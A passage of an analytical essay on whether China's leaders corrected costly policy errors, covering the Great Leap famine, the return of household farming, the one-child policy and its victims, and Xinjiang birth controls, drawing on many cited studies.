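In 1958 Mao Zedong, the party chairman, began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged farms into people's communes, which owned the land and livestock and fed their members in communal dining halls. Since 1953 the state had been the only legal buyer of grain. Under this system, known as procurement, villages had to sell the state a quota of grain at fixed prices, and the state used it to feed the cities and for export.

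Local officials competed to please Mao by reporting impossible harvests. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, trace these claims from a commune in Henan province that reported about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare in June 1958. By September Guangdong was reporting a rice yield of some 450 tonnes per hectare. The true national average for grain was about 1.6 tonnes. All 22 provinces in their data overstated the 1958 harvest, Jilin by 13 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. Leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and cut the area sown with it by about a tenth in 1959. Some 41 million workers had already left farming, many of them to make steel. The grain harvest fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 143.5 million in 1960.

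Researchers measure the famine's toll in excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal years. Bernstein (2013), reviewing *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents edited by Zhou Xun, gives a national death rate of 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. In a population of about 650 million, that increase amounts to about 9.5 million extra deaths in one year. Fan and colleagues estimate about 4 million excess deaths in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, and cite totals of 16 to 30 million from earlier work. Kung and Zhou (2020) use 30 million, roughly 5 per cent of China's population in 1953. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million or more. The totals differ mainly because officials left many deaths unregistered and researchers disagree about the normal death rate.

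### Why the famine continued

The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that the countryside kept enough grain, on average, to avoid a severe famine, and that more people died in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the government set quotas in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when crops failed.

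Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. The government expects 300 kilograms per person from a fertile county and 220 from a poor one, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile county grows 240 kilograms and keeps 140, while the poor county grows 176 and keeps 156, so hunger is worse in the fertile county.

Fan and colleagues reply that procurement had been flexible before. After the floods of 1954, the government lowered Hubei's quota and sent grain into the province, which normally exported it. They think the system failed to adjust in 1959 and 1960 because Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were. To test this, they compared how much grain Beijing had each province send out from 1954 to 1966 with how much procured grain provincial officials chose to sell back to villages. Provincial officials were already selling back more in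 the worst-hit provinces by 1959, but Beijing did not reduce what it took from those provinces until 1961.

Officials who wanted promotion had a reason to keep quiet. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, and this difference was associated with roughly 1.1 more deaths per thousand people.

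China's leaders had received plenty of warnings about the famine, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole delay. That makes the case relevant to whether rulers disregard suffering they know about. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. Li Ruojian (2008), in *Institutional Failure in the Making of the Great Famine*, quotes an internal report by the state news agency from January 1959 that listed 45,000 deaths among people with famine oedema in the province of Yunnan alone. Middle- and high-ranking officials read such reports. Mao expressed concern about starvation in Yunnan in October 1958 and, the following spring, about some 25 million people at risk.

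Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, shows that by late 1958 Mao also understood one of the causes. Officials were working peasants to exhaustion because they feared being labelled "rightist", which could end their careers. Mao wanted them to stop the abuses without giving up the Leap.

That chance ended when the leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July and August 1959. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports, though it did not mention famine. Mao dismissed Peng and began a harsher campaign against rightists. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and later found that 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. The state took 39.7 per cent of the 1959 harvest, up from 29.4 per cent the year before. Local officials opened villagers' letters to Mao and punished the writers. A man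 in Sichuan who begged the authorities to save his village was savagely beaten.

Mao may well not have known in early 1960 that millions were dying, but he had done much to cause his own ignorance. Unlike the ruler in the dictator's dilemma, he had heard some of the truth and punished the people most likely to tell him the rest.

Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao knowingly accepted the deaths, partly because ignoring them would have been politically suicidal. That reasoning assumes that rulers respond to threats to their power, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Mao seems to have thought the risk of rebellion was small. At a meeting in March 1959 he said that peasants would not rebel as long as procurement stayed below a third of the crop. He added that it was better for half the people to die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein takes the second remark as one of Mao's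 exaggerations, and the historian Anthony Garnaut has argued that Mao was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects. The remark about rebellion is less ambiguous and fits the survival version of the claim.

### City shortages and the retreat of 1960–1962

China's leaders acted on shortages in the cities months before they tried to end the famine in the countryside. *Several Problems Concerning Grain Production and Sales in the Years from 1958 to 1962* (Luo 2006) describes how the party set up a special command in February 1960 to rush grain to Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and the industrial province of Liaoning. In Anhui province, nearly 7 per cent of the people died that year. Teiwes and Sun's study of the retreat reports that the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Anhui's leader for grain that spring when those cities and the nuclear test areas ran short.

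In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people, one in seven, had died of hunger and violence. He was shocked and ordered investigations, and even sent his bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening. But he blamed local officials and class enemies rather than the policy.

In the same months the supply of grain to the cities was failing. In November the state's grain transfers reached only 64 per cent of the planned amount, which Luo attributes to the countryside having no surplus left to send. Paltemaa, in *Great Leap famine, 1958-62 (Urban Perspective)*, concludes that the government took real emergency measures only once it saw that the provinces could no longer feed the cities. The Xinyang report arrived at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether the leaders acted because of the report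 or the urban grain shortage.

The distribution of food is better evidence of their priorities. Luo's figures show how differently the government treated the two populations:

| Year | Grain eaten per city resident (kg) | Grain eaten per rural resident (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 186 | 201 |
| 1959 | 201 | 183 |
| 1960 | 193 | 156 |
| 1961 | 180 | 154 |
| 1962 | 184 | 161 |

City residents ate more in 1959 than in 1958, although the harvest had fallen by 15 per cent. In 1960 they ate only 1.5 per cent less than in 1957, while the countryside was left with 37 per cent less grain per person, including seed and fodder. Paltemaa calculates from official statistics that the famine killed about 4,000 registered residents of Tianjin over three years. The figure may be too low, but even a much higher one would be small compared with the number of deaths in the countryside.

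At the end of 1960 Zhou and the economic planner Chen Yun persuaded the party to import grain. China had exported a net 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest figure of the decade, and was still exporting in 1960. In 1961 it bought 5.81 million tonnes, mostly from Canada and Australia, and over the next few years grain imports used about a quarter of its foreign currency. Paltemaa estimates that about 80 per cent of the foreign grain went to the cities.

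The imports still helped villagers, because the government no longer had to take as much grain from them. Procurement fell from 51 million tonnes in 1960 to 40 million in 1961. Deaths fell by about four-fifths that year, although rural people ate slightly less grain on average than in 1960. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop in deaths to national relief efforts. If relief could save so many people when food was scarcest, it could presumably have done so a year earlier, when state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes of grain.

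The government also reduced the number of people it had to feed. Between January 1961 and June 1963 it cut the urban population by 26 million, and about two-thirds of the nearly 19 million workers it laid off went back to the countryside. By late 1963 this policy had saved some 7 million tonnes of grain. Many of the people sent away had come from villages during the Leap. The policy looks more like an effort to protect a smaller urban core, including the officials who had their own special shops, than an effort to please everyone living in a city.

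It is harder to judge whether the leaders feared a revolt. The police ministry received reports of 30,000 train robberies by groups between September 1960 and January 1961, and hungry people rioted and raided granaries. Yet Li Ruojian's *Social Unrest and Control in the Great Leap and the Difficult Period* (2007) finds that the famine, unlike many earlier ones in China, did not set off widespread upheaval. A London Review of Books review of Yang Jisheng's *Tombstone* describes militiamen stopping refugees on the roads and beating them. Villagers were weak, scattered and under guard, so their deaths alone were unlikely to bring down the regime. Empty granaries in Beijing and Shanghai were a greater danger, and the granaries would have run out again if villagers had been too weak to plant.

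The evidence therefore favours the claim that autocracies correct errors that hurt the regime over the claim that they correct only errors that threaten its survival. The leaders may still have cared about the peasants. Liu Shaoqi, second in the party after Mao, spent weeks in villages in his home province in 1961 and came back convinced that the Great Leap Forward had failed. He might have pressed for change even if the cities had had enough food. But the government did not change course while only the villages were starving.

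### Mao's ban on household farming

In 1961 the party abolished the dining halls, gave families back their private plots and moved decisions about work and income down to smaller groups. Some provinces went further, including Anhui, which assigned fields to individual households. Each household owed the collective a fixed amount and earned a reward for anything it produced beyond that. Zeng Xisheng, the provincial leader who had sent grain out of the province during the famine, promoted the system, and Mao agreed to a trial. Within a year the system had spread to most of the province.

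By mid-1962 Chen Yun, Deng Xiaoping and the party's chief of rural policy, Deng Zihui, favoured allowing household farming in some form. Mao condemned it that August at the seaside resort of Beidaihe, and again at a Central Committee meeting in September. Local officials then forced families back into collective work.

The timing suits the claim, since Mao tolerated household farming during the emergency and banned it after grain output had begun to recover. But the ban probably made the state poorer, because household farming had helped to raise output. Mao believed that household farming would divide villages into rich and poor and lead back to capitalism. He may also have seen it as a challenge from colleagues who had criticised the Leap at a conference of 7,000 officials in January. Unlike Tsunayoshi's convictions, which seem to have led him to correct wrongs, Mao's seem to have prolonged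 an error that had become expensive.

The ban did not restore the policies that had caused the famine. Production teams of a few dozen households kept control of their own harvest, and the dining halls stayed closed. China had no severe famine after 1962, according to Lu Ling's 2018 review of Felix Wemheuer's *Famine Politics*, which attributes the finding to Wemheuer. The government thus ended the deadliest part of its error about two years after the worst of the dying began, but took another two decades to end collective farming.

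### The return of household farming, 1978–1984

The government has often told the story that in the winter of 1978, two years after Mao died, 18 families in the village of Xiaogang, in Anhui, secretly divided their collective's land. In this story, their grain output rose to 3.6 times its previous level the next year, and the rest of China followed. Huaiyin Li, in *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China*, notes that historians dispute the story and that Anhui was reviving the policy of the early 1960s.

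Huaiyin Li also questions whether collectives always made people lazy. In interviews, 131 former members from 16 provinces recalled a good deal of idling when the team paid everyone the same for a day's work, but competing to do more when it paid by the task. One man estimated that four people could then finish a job that otherwise took five. Eisenman (2014), in *Burying the Commune*, goes further and rejects the view that the communes failed economically. He attributes their end to the political victory of Deng Xiaoping and his allies over rivals committed to Mao's policies. Gaofeng Meng, in *Introduction of the Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China*, takes a middle position and describes the change as an interaction between peasants, local officials and the central leadership.

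The order in which Beijing permitted household farming reveals something about its motives. In December 1978 the leaders still prohibited it. In September 1980 they allowed it in remote and poor areas where villages had long relied on the state for grain, loans and relief. They endorsed it nationally in 1982, and by the end of 1983 nearly all rural households had adopted it. Under this household responsibility system, the village still owned the land, but each family farmed its own plot, met a quota and kept the rest.

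The poorest villages were the hungriest, so a compassionate government might have begun the retreat there. They were also the villages where collective farming cost the treasury most and supplied the cities least. Huaiyin Li thinks the reformers chose household farming because it could produce quick results at no cost, when they had little room to reduce what the state took from agriculture. In December 1978, Chen Yun warned a party conference that if the leaders kept failing to solve rural poverty, peasants might rebel and village party secretaries might lead them into the cities to beg.

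Chen may have exaggerated the danger to win over colleagues, as Alexander II perhaps did when he spoke to Moscow's nobles about serfdom. But his warning still shows which argument he expected them to take seriously. Growth, revenue, the struggle to succeed Mao and some fear of unrest all gave the leaders reasons to reform, so the claim can explain the reform without relying on their sympathy.

### Whether the famine made reform possible

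The political scientist Dali Yang puts more weight on what villagers had learned. In *Calamity and Reform in China* (1996), he argues that the famine gave peasants and local officials a lasting reason to distrust collective farming. People who had watched relatives starve under the communes wanted their own fields, and officials who had also seen the starvation were less willing to stop them. When central control loosened after Mao's death, they acted on that distrust. Anhui, which had the highest death rate in 1960, led the move away from collective farming, and Guizhou, where the rate was about twice the national average, was also early.

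Comparing a few provinces is a weak test, because those with many famine deaths may have differed in other ways. They tended to be grain producers with radical leaders during the Leap, and Anhui happened to have a reformer, Wan Li, in charge in the late 1970s. Bai and Kung (2014), in *The shaping of an institutional choice*, therefore used variation in weather, which is unlikely to reflect the politics of a province's leaders. They compared how quickly provinces gave up collective farming between 1978 and 1984, and tested whether bad weather affected the pace differently where the famine had been worse.

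Collectives can organise irrigation, which is most useful in a drought or flood. Bai and Kung found that bad weather tended to strengthen the collectives. In provinces that had suffered more in the famine, however, the effect reversed, and bad weather went with a faster move to family farming. It also reversed where irrigation and other public goods were already well developed, perhaps because families there could use the existing canals without the collective.

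An invented example shows how such a reversal could work. Suppose that F percent of a province's people died in the famine, and that a year of bad weather changes the share of villages adopting family farming by −6 + 2F percentage points. Bad weather then lowers adoption by 6 points if there were no famine deaths, has no effect at F = 3, and raises adoption by 4 points at F = 5. A drought could make people value the collective in a province where few had died, but remind people of the famine in a province where many had.

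This result supports Yang's view that the famine changed what villagers and local officials wanted, but it does less to explain why Beijing let them have it. Many peasants in Anhui had wanted household farming in 1962 too, and Mao had stopped it. Reform from below is also compatible with the claim that autocracies correct errors that hurt their rulers, even if those errors don't threaten the regime. Unlike the people who starved in 1960, villagers who worked half-heartedly for the collective could make a bad policy hurt their rulers without threatening to overthrow them, because they deprived the state of grain.

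### Admission and compensation

The party admitted fault to its own officials before it did so in public. At the January 1962 conference, Liu Shaoqi repeated what peasants had told him, that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made, and Mao accepted some responsibility. Houser, Sands and Xiao (2005) tested that division with provincial population data. They found that national policy mattered more than the weather, though the weather also contributed, especially in very wet provinces.

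In 1981 the party's official resolution on its history blamed Mao and other leaders for the errors of the Leap, and also blamed natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. It mentioned serious losses to the country and people but gave no death toll and did not use the word famine. The resolution is weak evidence of remorse, because Deng Xiaoping's government was by then dismantling Mao's policies and had a reason to criticise him.

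In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), Dikötter complained that the party was still covering up the disaster, usually by blaming the weather. But scholars inside China had studied the death toll, the causes and the government's response for more than three decades, according to Jia and Zhu's survey of Chinese research on the famine (2015). Historians there could correct official errors in journals, though few villagers would read them.

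In June 1961 the government ordered communes and state bodies to repay households and production teams for property they had seized during the Great Leap Forward, such as tools, houses and animals. Officials often paid late or only in part. Still, the order benefited people with little power, and it is among the better evidence that the leaders felt some obligation towards them. The leaders also had a practical reason to order repayment, because families who expected to lose their pigs again would not have raised any.

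The party has never set up a national programme to compensate the families of the dead, or built a national memorial to the villagers who starved. It did more for officials, many of whom were among the millions of people it cleared in 1962 after wrongly punishing them in the campaign that followed Lushan. Mao refused to include Peng Dehuai, who died in custody in 1974. The party cleared Peng's name in December 1978, as it was turning away from Mao's policies.

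## What ended with the one-child policy and what did not

China's one-child policy began just as families were taking their fields back from the communes. Families who farmed for themselves wanted more children, especially sons, to help with the work. Village officials no longer controlled everyone's food and income, so they found it harder to enforce a birth limit. Thornton reports in *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* that by 1982 the birth rate was more than 25 per cent higher than in 1978.

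The government responded with force. Brookings' *The end of China's one-child policy* counts 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices (IUDs) in 1983, a year with about 21 million births. A large proportion of the patients had not consented. The claim depends on whether the rulers eventually ended the policy because of what it did to these people or because they needed workers.

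### Harms the government knew about

China's leaders announced the one-child policy in September 1980 in an open letter to party members, which discussed the fear that parents would kill or abandon daughters. According to White's *Policy Case Study* (2019), the leaders at first discounted this fear. By 1984 reports of infanticide had multiplied, the official women's federation was demanding action, and angry relatives had beaten or even killed members of birth-control teams.

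The 1984 concession, which let rural couples with a daughter try again for a son, gave parents some of what they wanted but did much less for unwanted girls. Parents abandoned more infants when enforcement tightened again in the late 1980s and 1990s, and ultrasound scans then allowed them to abort girls. The 2010 census found nearly 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. At the normal ratio of about 106 to 100, there would have been about 111 girls for every 118 boys, so about 11 girls were missing for every 100 counted, though parents had hidden some of them from officials.

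The harshest enforcement came after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Yi Fuxian, a scientist in the United States who campaigned against the policy, writes in Free Malaysia Today that doctors sterilised 41 million women and performed abortions on 110 million between 1988 and 1998, often by coercion. In two counties of Shandong province, officials forcibly ended every pregnancy from May to August 1991, according to Human Rights Watch.

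The government tried to restrain its officials long before it dropped the limit. In 1995 it prohibited seven practices, including beating or detaining offenders and their relatives and destroying their houses and crops. White attributes the ban partly to unrest among villagers, who complained that officials used birth control as an excuse to extract money. But UN conferences in Cairo in 1994 and Beijing in 1995 had also made women's rights central to population policy, and many Chinese demographers and family-planning officials welcomed the new approach. Some of the people behind the ban may well have acted from conviction, though the leaders who approved it had reason to worry about unrest.

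### The reasons for ending the limit

When the government decided to let all couples have two children, it justified the change mainly in terms of labour and growth. The National Health Commission's *Universal two-child policy to promote a balanced population development* (2015) promised a larger labour supply, less pressure from ageing and sustainable economic growth. It also mentioned family happiness, but credited family planning with "remarkable achievements" and acknowledged no abuses. Xinhua (2015), the state news agency, carried President Xi Jinping's explanation that over 15 per cent of the population was 60 or older and the working-age population had begun to shrink.

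The reasons for the three-child policy of 2021 were similar. Xinhua's *China's three-child policy to improve demographic structure* (2021) reported that the health authority expected the policy to increase the population's contribution to growth. China Daily reported that the party's Politburo wanted to preserve the country's advantages in human resources. The law still sets a limit of three children, but in 2021 the government stopped fining parents who exceed it.

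How the government treated past offenders is better evidence of its motives than these statements are. *China*, a 2016 research note by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, cites an official news portal as saying that parents who had an unauthorised second child before midnight on 31 December 2015 owed a heavy fine, while parents whose baby arrived after midnight owed nothing. If the leaders had come to think the limit was wrong, they would have had good reason to cancel the outstanding fines.

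The government was more generous to women still of childbearing age, about two-thirds of whom had an IUD or had been sterilised. White reports that an amended law of January 2016 let couples choose their own contraception, and that the health authorities offered free surgery to remove IUDs or reverse sterilisations. This gave some women back the ability to have children, which officials had taken from them. But the government now wanted these women to conceive, so the offer is not much evidence of remorse.

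The end of the one-child policy counts against the claim that autocracies correct only errors that threaten the regime's survival, because neither an ageing population nor a revolt over the birth limit was about to bring down the regime in 2015. The wider claim, that they correct only errors that harm the rulers in some way, explains the decision well.

### Two decades of delay

Fertility fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 births per woman in the early 1990s. The 2000 census recorded a rate of 1.22. Yet the government reaffirmed the one-child policy that year and made it law in 2001. Scholars from leading research institutes appealed for a change in April 2004, January 2009 and January 2015. The leaders first relaxed the rules nationally in November 2013, when they allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child.

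This delay does not refute the claim, but it does count against the idea that rulers respond promptly to their own costs.

The government was slow to end the policy partly because the economic damage appeared late. Children whose births it prevented in 1992 would not have started work until about 2010, and China's working-age population began to shrink only around 2012. Until then, the government saved money on schools and factories had plenty of workers. Leaders who expected to retire within ten years could leave the problem to their successors.

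Bad information also played a part. Local officials had hidden births for years to meet their targets, so when the census of 2000 showed a real decline in fertility, the leaders assumed that it had missed many children. Officials revised the fertility rate from 1.22 to 1.8. The suspicion had some basis, since many Chinese demographers had doubted an official figure of 1.4 in the 1990s. But the revision also protected the policy. Yi recalls that in 2007 a spokesman for the family-planning commission admitted that a rate of 1.2 would make family planning unnecessary. Local officials had also misled their superiors during the Great Leap Forward, when they exaggerated harvests and hid a disaster.

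The family-planning bureaucracy had its own reasons to resist change. Thornton reports that by 2005 it employed more than 500,000 people in 82,350 offices, with another 1.2 million officials working in neighbourhoods and villages. Yi says that the commission blocked a new edition of his book criticising the policy, and that 17 official demographers predicted that a nationwide two-child policy would push fertility above 4.4 births per woman. Yi had a personal stake in this dispute, but the timing of the reform also suggests that the bureaucracy mattered. The government merged the commission into the health ministry in March 2013 and relaxed the policy eight months later. However, a new leadership under Xi had also just taken over, so either change could explain the relaxation.

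Many leaders also believed in the policy. Officials boasted that it had prevented 400 million births, and some supporters credited it with the economic boom. But fertility had already fallen from 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1977, under a milder campaign for later marriage and fewer children.

Stanford SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades* summarises a 2025 study in which the economists Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi estimated how much the one-child policy contributed to the fall in fertility. They used census data on nearly 4 million women to compare the Han majority with ethnic minorities, most of whom were allowed to have two or three children in the 1980s. During that decade, the probability that a woman had at least two children fell by 28.7 percentage points, from 95.5 to 66.8 per cent. By the 1990 census, about 67 per cent of Han women had a second child,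 compared with 78 per cent of similar minority women. This 11-point gap is about 38 per cent of the total fall. If fertility in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, as the method assumes, more than three-fifths of the decline had other causes, such as education and the rising cost of raising a child.

Leaders who overestimated the policy's effect feared what would happen without it. The partial relaxation of 2013 reassured them, because by August 2015 only 1.69 million of more than 11 million eligible couples had applied to have a second child. Two months later they extended the right to everyone. Brookings concludes that the change came at least a decade too late, and blames the bureaucracy and leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule. Like Mao's opposition to household farming, the leaders' belief in birth control prolonged an error that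 was hurting the state.

Yi contrasts this delay with India, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi introduced coercive family planning in 1975. Voters removed her two years later, and the policy soon ended. Gandhi had suspended civil liberties and postponed elections, so India corrected the error only after she agreed to let people vote. Officials had sterilised many of those voters and might have sterilised others next, so the comparison shows how elections can protect adults from their government, but not how they protect infants.

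### Payments to bereaved parents

Parents who lost their only child and did not have or adopt another have received more help than the policy's other victims. The national statistics bureau estimated 660,000 such mothers aged 30 to 64 in 2010, and independent estimates are higher. These parents often have nobody to support them in old age or to sign the consent form for an operation. Reuters' *China* describes Huang Peiyao, who worked in a factory where inspectors monitored women's pregnancies. Huang aborted a second pregnancy, and her only son died after a car accident in 2011. She later adopted a girl, which disqualified her from state aid.

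The first help came before any national protest. *Exploring the Dynamics between Specialization and De-Specialization of Welfare Experiences* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2006 government decision and a pilot scheme that began in 2007. This is some evidence that officials responded to need without pressure. But the state had promised in the 1980s to look after one-child parents in old age, and because the policy was still in force, helping parents who had obeyed it would also have encouraged others to obey.

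Later improvements look more like concessions. Yang's dissertation, *Population Policy and Governance at the Local Level*, is based on interviews with family-planning officials in three cities. It lists the parents' petitions to the central government and the minimum payments the government set.

| Petitions to the central government | Next change in the minimum monthly payment per parent |
|---|---|
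| May 2010, over 600 signatures | Nationwide standard of 100 yuan, 2010 |
| June 2012, 2,432 signatures | 340 yuan in cities and 170 in the countryside, December 2013 |
| Two in 2014 and two in 2015, one from over 7,700 families | 340 yuan everywhere, 2016 |
| None that Yang records | 450 yuan everywhere, 2018 |

The petitions may not have caused every increase. The December 2013 increase came a month after the government allowed more couples to have a second child, and Yang thinks it was probably also meant to calm parents for whom that change came too late. But the parents were clearly pressing the government. About 800 of them protested in Beijing in May 2015, according to Radio Free Asia's *Elderly Bereaved Parents Blame Lack of Pension on China's One-Child Policy*, and asked on their banners who should bear the risk of government policies. Caixin's *Parents Who Have Lost Only Child Gather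 in Front of Family Planning* (2015) reported that some 500 gathered that December. Yang finds no national petitions after 2015, but hundreds of parents protested in Beijing in April 2016, according to a Reuters report carried by Club of Mozambique (2016).

These parents were elderly and often poor, and they could not threaten the regime. Local officials still feared them, because superiors judged officials partly on whether they kept the peace, and a failure could end a career. When about 80 parents travelled to Beijing in June 2012, local family-planning officials rushed there by plane and high-speed train to bring them home.

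The government has increased the payments but refuses to call them compensation. It classes them as support for families with "special difficulties" and denies that family planning caused the parents' situation. Officials argue that the parents could have had more children despite the policy, although they would have faced heavy fines and might have lost their jobs. The parents want the government to accept responsibility. Chen and Chen, in *The State Owes Us*, describe how the parents present their loss as a patriotic sacrifice for which the state owes them.

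The government has not set up a comparable national programme to compensate women for forced abortion or sterilisation, though far more people suffered these. This difference fits the claim if bereaved parents caused more trouble. They found one another online and took their protests to Beijing, while many of the women lived in scattered villages and had suffered decades earlier. But the government may also have wanted to reward obedience. The bereaved parents had followed the rules, and in 2012 some of them attacked families who had broken the rules and escaped the fines. Many of the women had become pregnant without permission, so compensating them would have meant admitting that the state had been wrong to punish them.

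### Redress after publicity

In June 2012 officials in Zhenping, a county in Shaanxi province, forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy. Her family had not paid the 40,000 yuan that the officials demanded for a second child. Relatives posted a photograph online of Feng in a hospital bed beside the dead foetus, which caused outrage across China. The city government apologised, dismissed two officials and punished several others. In July the family accepted a payment of about 70,000 yuan.

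Within weeks, Feng received an apology and money, and officials were punished. Millions of other women had suffered forced abortions and received nothing, so publicity probably explains why her case was treated differently. Experiments on how Chinese officials respond to online complaints support this explanation. But higher officials treated the abortion as a violation of existing rules by local staff, and the one-child policy remained in force. After the family spoke to foreign journalists, people marched near their home with banners calling them traitors.

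Something similar happened in early 2022, when a video showed a mother of eight chained in a shed in Jiangsu province. Traffickers had sold her several times since 1998. Human Rights Watch links such trafficking to the shortage of women that the one-child policy helped to create. It says the authorities first tried to cover up the case, but arrested several people, including her husband, after a public outcry. Neither woman alone could have forced the government to act, but other people's anger gave it a reason to, as in the British campaign against the slave trade.

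### Children without papers

Children whose births broke the rules often had no household registration, or *hukou*, which people in China need for schooling and medical insurance. Local governments withheld it to make parents pay their fines. The fines could reach ten times a person's annual disposable income, until new rules in 2014 capped them at three times the local average. The 2010 census suggested that about 13 million people were unregistered. Caixin's *Going the Last Mile on Hukou Reform* (2016) cites a finding by state planners that 60 per cent of them had been born in breach of the one-child rule, which would be nearly 8 million.

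In January 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered local governments to register everyone without preconditions. By the end of the year, they had registered more than 1.43 million people, according to Xinhua. This part of the reform looks most like a correction made for people with little political voice. Young children could not petition for a *hukou*, and their parents, who might owe a fine, had reason to keep quiet. Registration also obliged the state to provide more services.

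The government said it was acting partly for the children's sake. The National Health Commission's *State Council urges registration of ‘hukou-less’ citizens* (2016) conceded that the civil rights of unregistered people had "not been well protected", and added that these people were considered an obstacle to reform of the registration system. Some critics suspected that the government also wanted to make the official population look younger by adding millions of mostly young people to it.

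The timing suggests that the government helped these children once it had less to lose by doing so. Officials had known about them for decades, but withholding registration was a way to enforce the birth limit. Once couples could have two children, the government had less need for this penalty. As early as 2014, while the limit still applied to many couples, Shandong and Fujian had begun to register children before their parents paid, so some officials may have wanted to spare the children sooner.

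After the order, families in Guangdong could register a child without first paying the fine, but they still owed it and could be sued if they did not pay. The government stopped punishing children for their parents' offence but still treated the births as offences. I think concern for the children probably played some part, because the government could have kept the old rule to help collect unpaid fines. But the government also gained better records and workers with legal papers, so the case does not refute the claim about costs.

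### Birth control in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, the government tightened birth control soon after relaxing it in the rest of the country. The region had long allowed minority couples one more child than Han couples. In 2017 it limited both groups to two children in towns and three in the countryside, and began to enforce the limits much more strictly.

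The UN human rights office examined the results in an August 2022 assessment, which drew on official statistics, government documents and interviews. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by nearly half, from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the rate for China as a whole fell by about a sixth. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 nationally. Some women told the office that officials had forced them to have IUDs, and documents listed having too many children as a reason for detention. The office found credible indications that coercive family planning had violated reproductive rights since 2017.

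China rejected the assessment as disinformation spread by hostile forces. Its government says that Xinjiang applies the same family-planning law to every ethnic group and that people choose freely whether to use contraception. It attributes the fall in births to economic development, later marriage and the decline of religious extremism, and notes that the Uyghur population grew during the 2010s. Most of that growth came before the new enforcement. Development and later marriage could explain a gradual decline, but they are unlikely to explain why births halved in two years while the sterilisation rate was more than seven times the national one. Officials can also use coercion to enforce a law that sets the same limits for everyone.

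The government intensified coercive birth control in Xinjiang while relaxing the national policy, which suggests that the leaders had not come to see coercion as wrong. The shortage of future workers was a reason to want more births in Xinjiang too, but the government was conducting a harsh security campaign there against what it called extremism and separatism, and seems to have regarded large Uyghur families as part of the problem. The United States, the European Union and others imposed sanctions over abuses in Xinjiang, but the leaders apparently consider control of the region more important than avoiding sanctions.

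### The campaign for more births

The government is now trying to get Han women to have children, with little success. China officially recorded 17.86 million births in 2016, the first year of the two-child policy. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, notes that this was 1.31 million more than in 2015, well short of the extra 3 million a year that Chinese officials had predicted. By 2025 births had fallen to 7.92 million, the lowest since records began in 1949.

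Thornton attributes the failure to the difference between preventing births and encouraging them. The state could prevent births by setting quotas, inspecting women and punishing officials who missed their targets, but to encourage them it needs the cooperation of indebted local governments, employers who don't want to pay for maternity leave, and couples who have become used to small families. Most subsidies are tiny compared with the cost of raising a child to 17, which one Chinese estimate from 2024 put at an average of 538,000 yuan, or more than 30,000 a year, when disposable income per person was about 41,000.

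The state still claims a say in reproduction. Jiangxi province has required women more than 14 weeks pregnant to get three signatures from medical staff before an abortion. In February 2026 a social media platform suspended a comedian who had joked that a sick wife would still have to cook for her husband and children, on the grounds that the joke created anxiety about marriage and childbirth. These cases support Eberstadt's view that the party had only changed how many births it allowed.

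The refusal to make amends may now be hurting the government's campaign for larger families. Officials told Yang they avoided promoting larger families too openly because they feared angering bereaved parents and inviting criticism of the old policy. They spent much of their time on these parents instead of on childcare. Yang also found that promoting births did little for an official's career, so officials might have neglected it anyway.

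Memories of coercion may discourage births more directly. Thornton cites interviews with 63 women who grew up in rural Fujian in the 1990s and remembered fearing as children that officials would catch them and separate them from their parents. Most considered the policy morally illegitimate, and decades later they still helped one another evade the state's rules. In a separate study of more than 2,300 young adults, those who had more siblings and whose parents had resented the policy trusted local government less and wanted fewer children. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the state's past conduct made people less likely to believe its present promises.

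Human Rights Watch has called for reparations and an apology to China's women, but concedes that an apology might not increase births much. That seems right, because fertility is also very low in South Korea and Taiwan, which never had a one-child policy, and an apology would not lower the cost of housing and education. The failure to repair past harm now hurts China's rulers, but probably much less than the other causes of low fertility do.

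China's leaders have not tried to end the trouble with bereaved parents by admitting wrongdoing. In a May 2023 speech, translated by Geopolitechs, Xi said that the party must "fully affirm the correctness and effectiveness" of family planning. An apology would cast doubt on a policy the party defended for 35 years. The officials Yang interviewed expected the trouble to fade only "after a few generations".

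## Experiments on what makes Chinese officials respond

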